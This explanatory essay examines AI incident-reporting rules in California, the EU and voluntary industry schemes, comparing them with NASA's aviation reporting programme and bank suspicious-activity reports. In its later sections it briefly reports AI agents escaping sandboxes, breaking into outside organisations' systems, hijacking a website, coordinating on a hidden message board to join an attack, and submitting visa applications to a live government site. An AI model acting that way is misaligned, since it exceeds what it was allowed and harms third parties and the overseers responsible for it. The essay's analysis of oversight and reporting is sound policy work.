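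California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter bill, asked the state to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In November a state report recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still recommendations. In Washington, the White House task force on AI announced in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked a defence official to design the process, but Congress has not passed a law requiring this.

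Widening a definition can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation gets people to report their own errors voluntarily. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to TWA's pilots.

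The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. They remove other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. If an account reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA.

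If the FAA later finds that a reported event broke a rule, it will not fine the person who reported it or suspend their licence, provided the breach was unintentional, they sent the report within ten days, and they had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million since 1976. Reporters' limited protection from penalties helps explain the volume. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and faces a 2% chance of a suspension that would cost $30,000 in pay. A report is then worth $600 to the pilot and takes half an hour to write. Unlike Cifas, the aviation scheme doesn't need to restrict access to its data, because it rewards reporting directly.

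| Scheme | Neutral keeper | Names removed | Protection from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports | Yes, NASA | Yes | Limited |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, a non-profit | No | None |
| Frontier Model Forum's exchange | No, the members' own body | Not disclosed | None |
| California's reports | Partly, as the attorney general enforces the law | Only in the yearly summary | None |
| EU reports | No, the Commission also issues fines | No | None |

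No AI scheme in the table combines the three features, and none offers the protection that makes an aviation report worth filing. The aviation scheme would need some adjustment to work for AI. NASA's reporters are individuals who could lose their licences, and the US has hundreds of thousands of them. There are so few frontier developers that removing names from a report would often fail to hide the company. A scheme for their employees would have more potential reporters. California has moved in that direction by protecting whistleblowers and letting members of the public submit reports, but an engineer who reports a colleague's mistake gains nothing from these measures.

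### Do reports follow the duty?

McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, told a US government workshop in May 2026 that product liability makes it politically difficult to collect reports of accidents and malfunctions. Companies collaborate more easily on security, where an outsider attacks the system. His explanation matches the banks' experience. If a chatbot gave a patient a dangerous drug dose, the patient's lawyers would want to know whether the developer had seen the same error before. A report the developer had filed in a shared database six months earlier would be written evidence that it had.

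Figures on financial crime fit the prediction that firms report mainly when they are required to. Only about 1.4% of the suspicious activity reports that US firms had to file in fiscal 2025 mentioned voluntary sharing under section 314(b). In the one comparable case in AI, the US road-safety regulator has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems, and it has received several thousand reports. That is the same order of magnitude as the AI Incident Database's total since 2018, which covers every kind of AI worldwide.

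The second half of 2026 is harder to reconcile with the prediction. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack without a state law requiring it, a day after describing another sandbox escape. Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar case. In September OpenAI published six more reports of troubling behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In October Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had itself told the government. The three companies voluntarily disclosed more than a dozen embarrassing failures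 in about three months.

Public exposure seems to have started the series of disclosures. Hugging Face had already published the breach when OpenAI came forward, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. Once one developer had admitted to an escape, the others risked looking worse if somebody else found theirs. Mission Local reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which its agents hijacked a German website. This pressure doesn't apply to incidents that nobody outside the company could discover. KQED noted that by late July Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed no such events, which could mean that none had happened or that some had not been disclosed.

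Voluntary reports also let the company control what outsiders learn. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents, but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it had responded. Their report revealed that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack, details that would not have come out under any existing US state law. The researchers could not establish whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

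The aviation figures also qualify the prediction. A voluntary pool of reports about people's own mistakes can grow very large if reporting lowers the reporter's risk, but AI developers who report their failures to a shared database today mostly increase their risk.

### Too many reports, or too little in them

Compulsory reporting can become defensive, with companies filing reports to protect themselves rather than to inform anyone. A bank may face a huge fine for failing to report a launderer but faces none for reporting an innocent customer, so it reports whenever it is in doubt. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) showed that raising the fines can leave the authorities worse informed, because if banks report almost everything, their reports no longer distinguish suspicious customers from the rest.

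Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that investigators in the EU followed up only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 US banks in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that law enforcement followed up a median of 4%. The other reports may still have been useful, because agencies search old reports when they open a new case, and banks usually don't hear about it. But more filings don't help an office that is already overloaded, as the Dutch intelligence unit was.

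AI regulators are far from having too many reports to handle. If ten developers each filed 100 reports a year, a regulator would receive 1,000, which a small team could read. Uninformative reports are a more immediate danger. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit will give the date, two cautious sentences and nothing about the cause, which would satisfy California's law. Tesla, for example, has claimed confidentiality for the written accounts in many of its crash reports, which leaves the public with only the time, place and type of vehicle.

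Whether a duty produces too many reports or too few depends partly on the size of the fine. In the earlier example, a developer with a serious failure to report faced an expected cost of $500,000 from the risk of a leak. If staying silent risks only California's maximum penalty of $1 million, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of getting caught is above 50%. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue. With a fine that large, reporting is cheaper if the chance of getting caught is above about 0.06%. The same developer might therefore report every doubtful case to the EU and almost nothing to California. The calculation ignores reputation and the risk that a court would treat a concealed failure more harshly, both of which favour reporting.

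Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer send a brief notice while it is still containing an incident, and a full account afterwards. They also suggest putting less urgent cases into periodic reports, which the law could let companies combine and anonymize. A low reporting threshold would be easier to justify if the first report took an hour to write. Regulators would also need the power to ask follow-up questions, as NASA's analysts do by phone. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns against deadlines too short for proper analysis. But its members would be filing the reports, and a long deadline also gives a company more time to decide what to leave out.

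If California's Office of Emergency Services reports in its first yearly summary that it reviewed no incidents in 2026, lawmakers will not be able to tell from that number whether developers had no incidents that met the reporting threshold or failed to report the ones they had.
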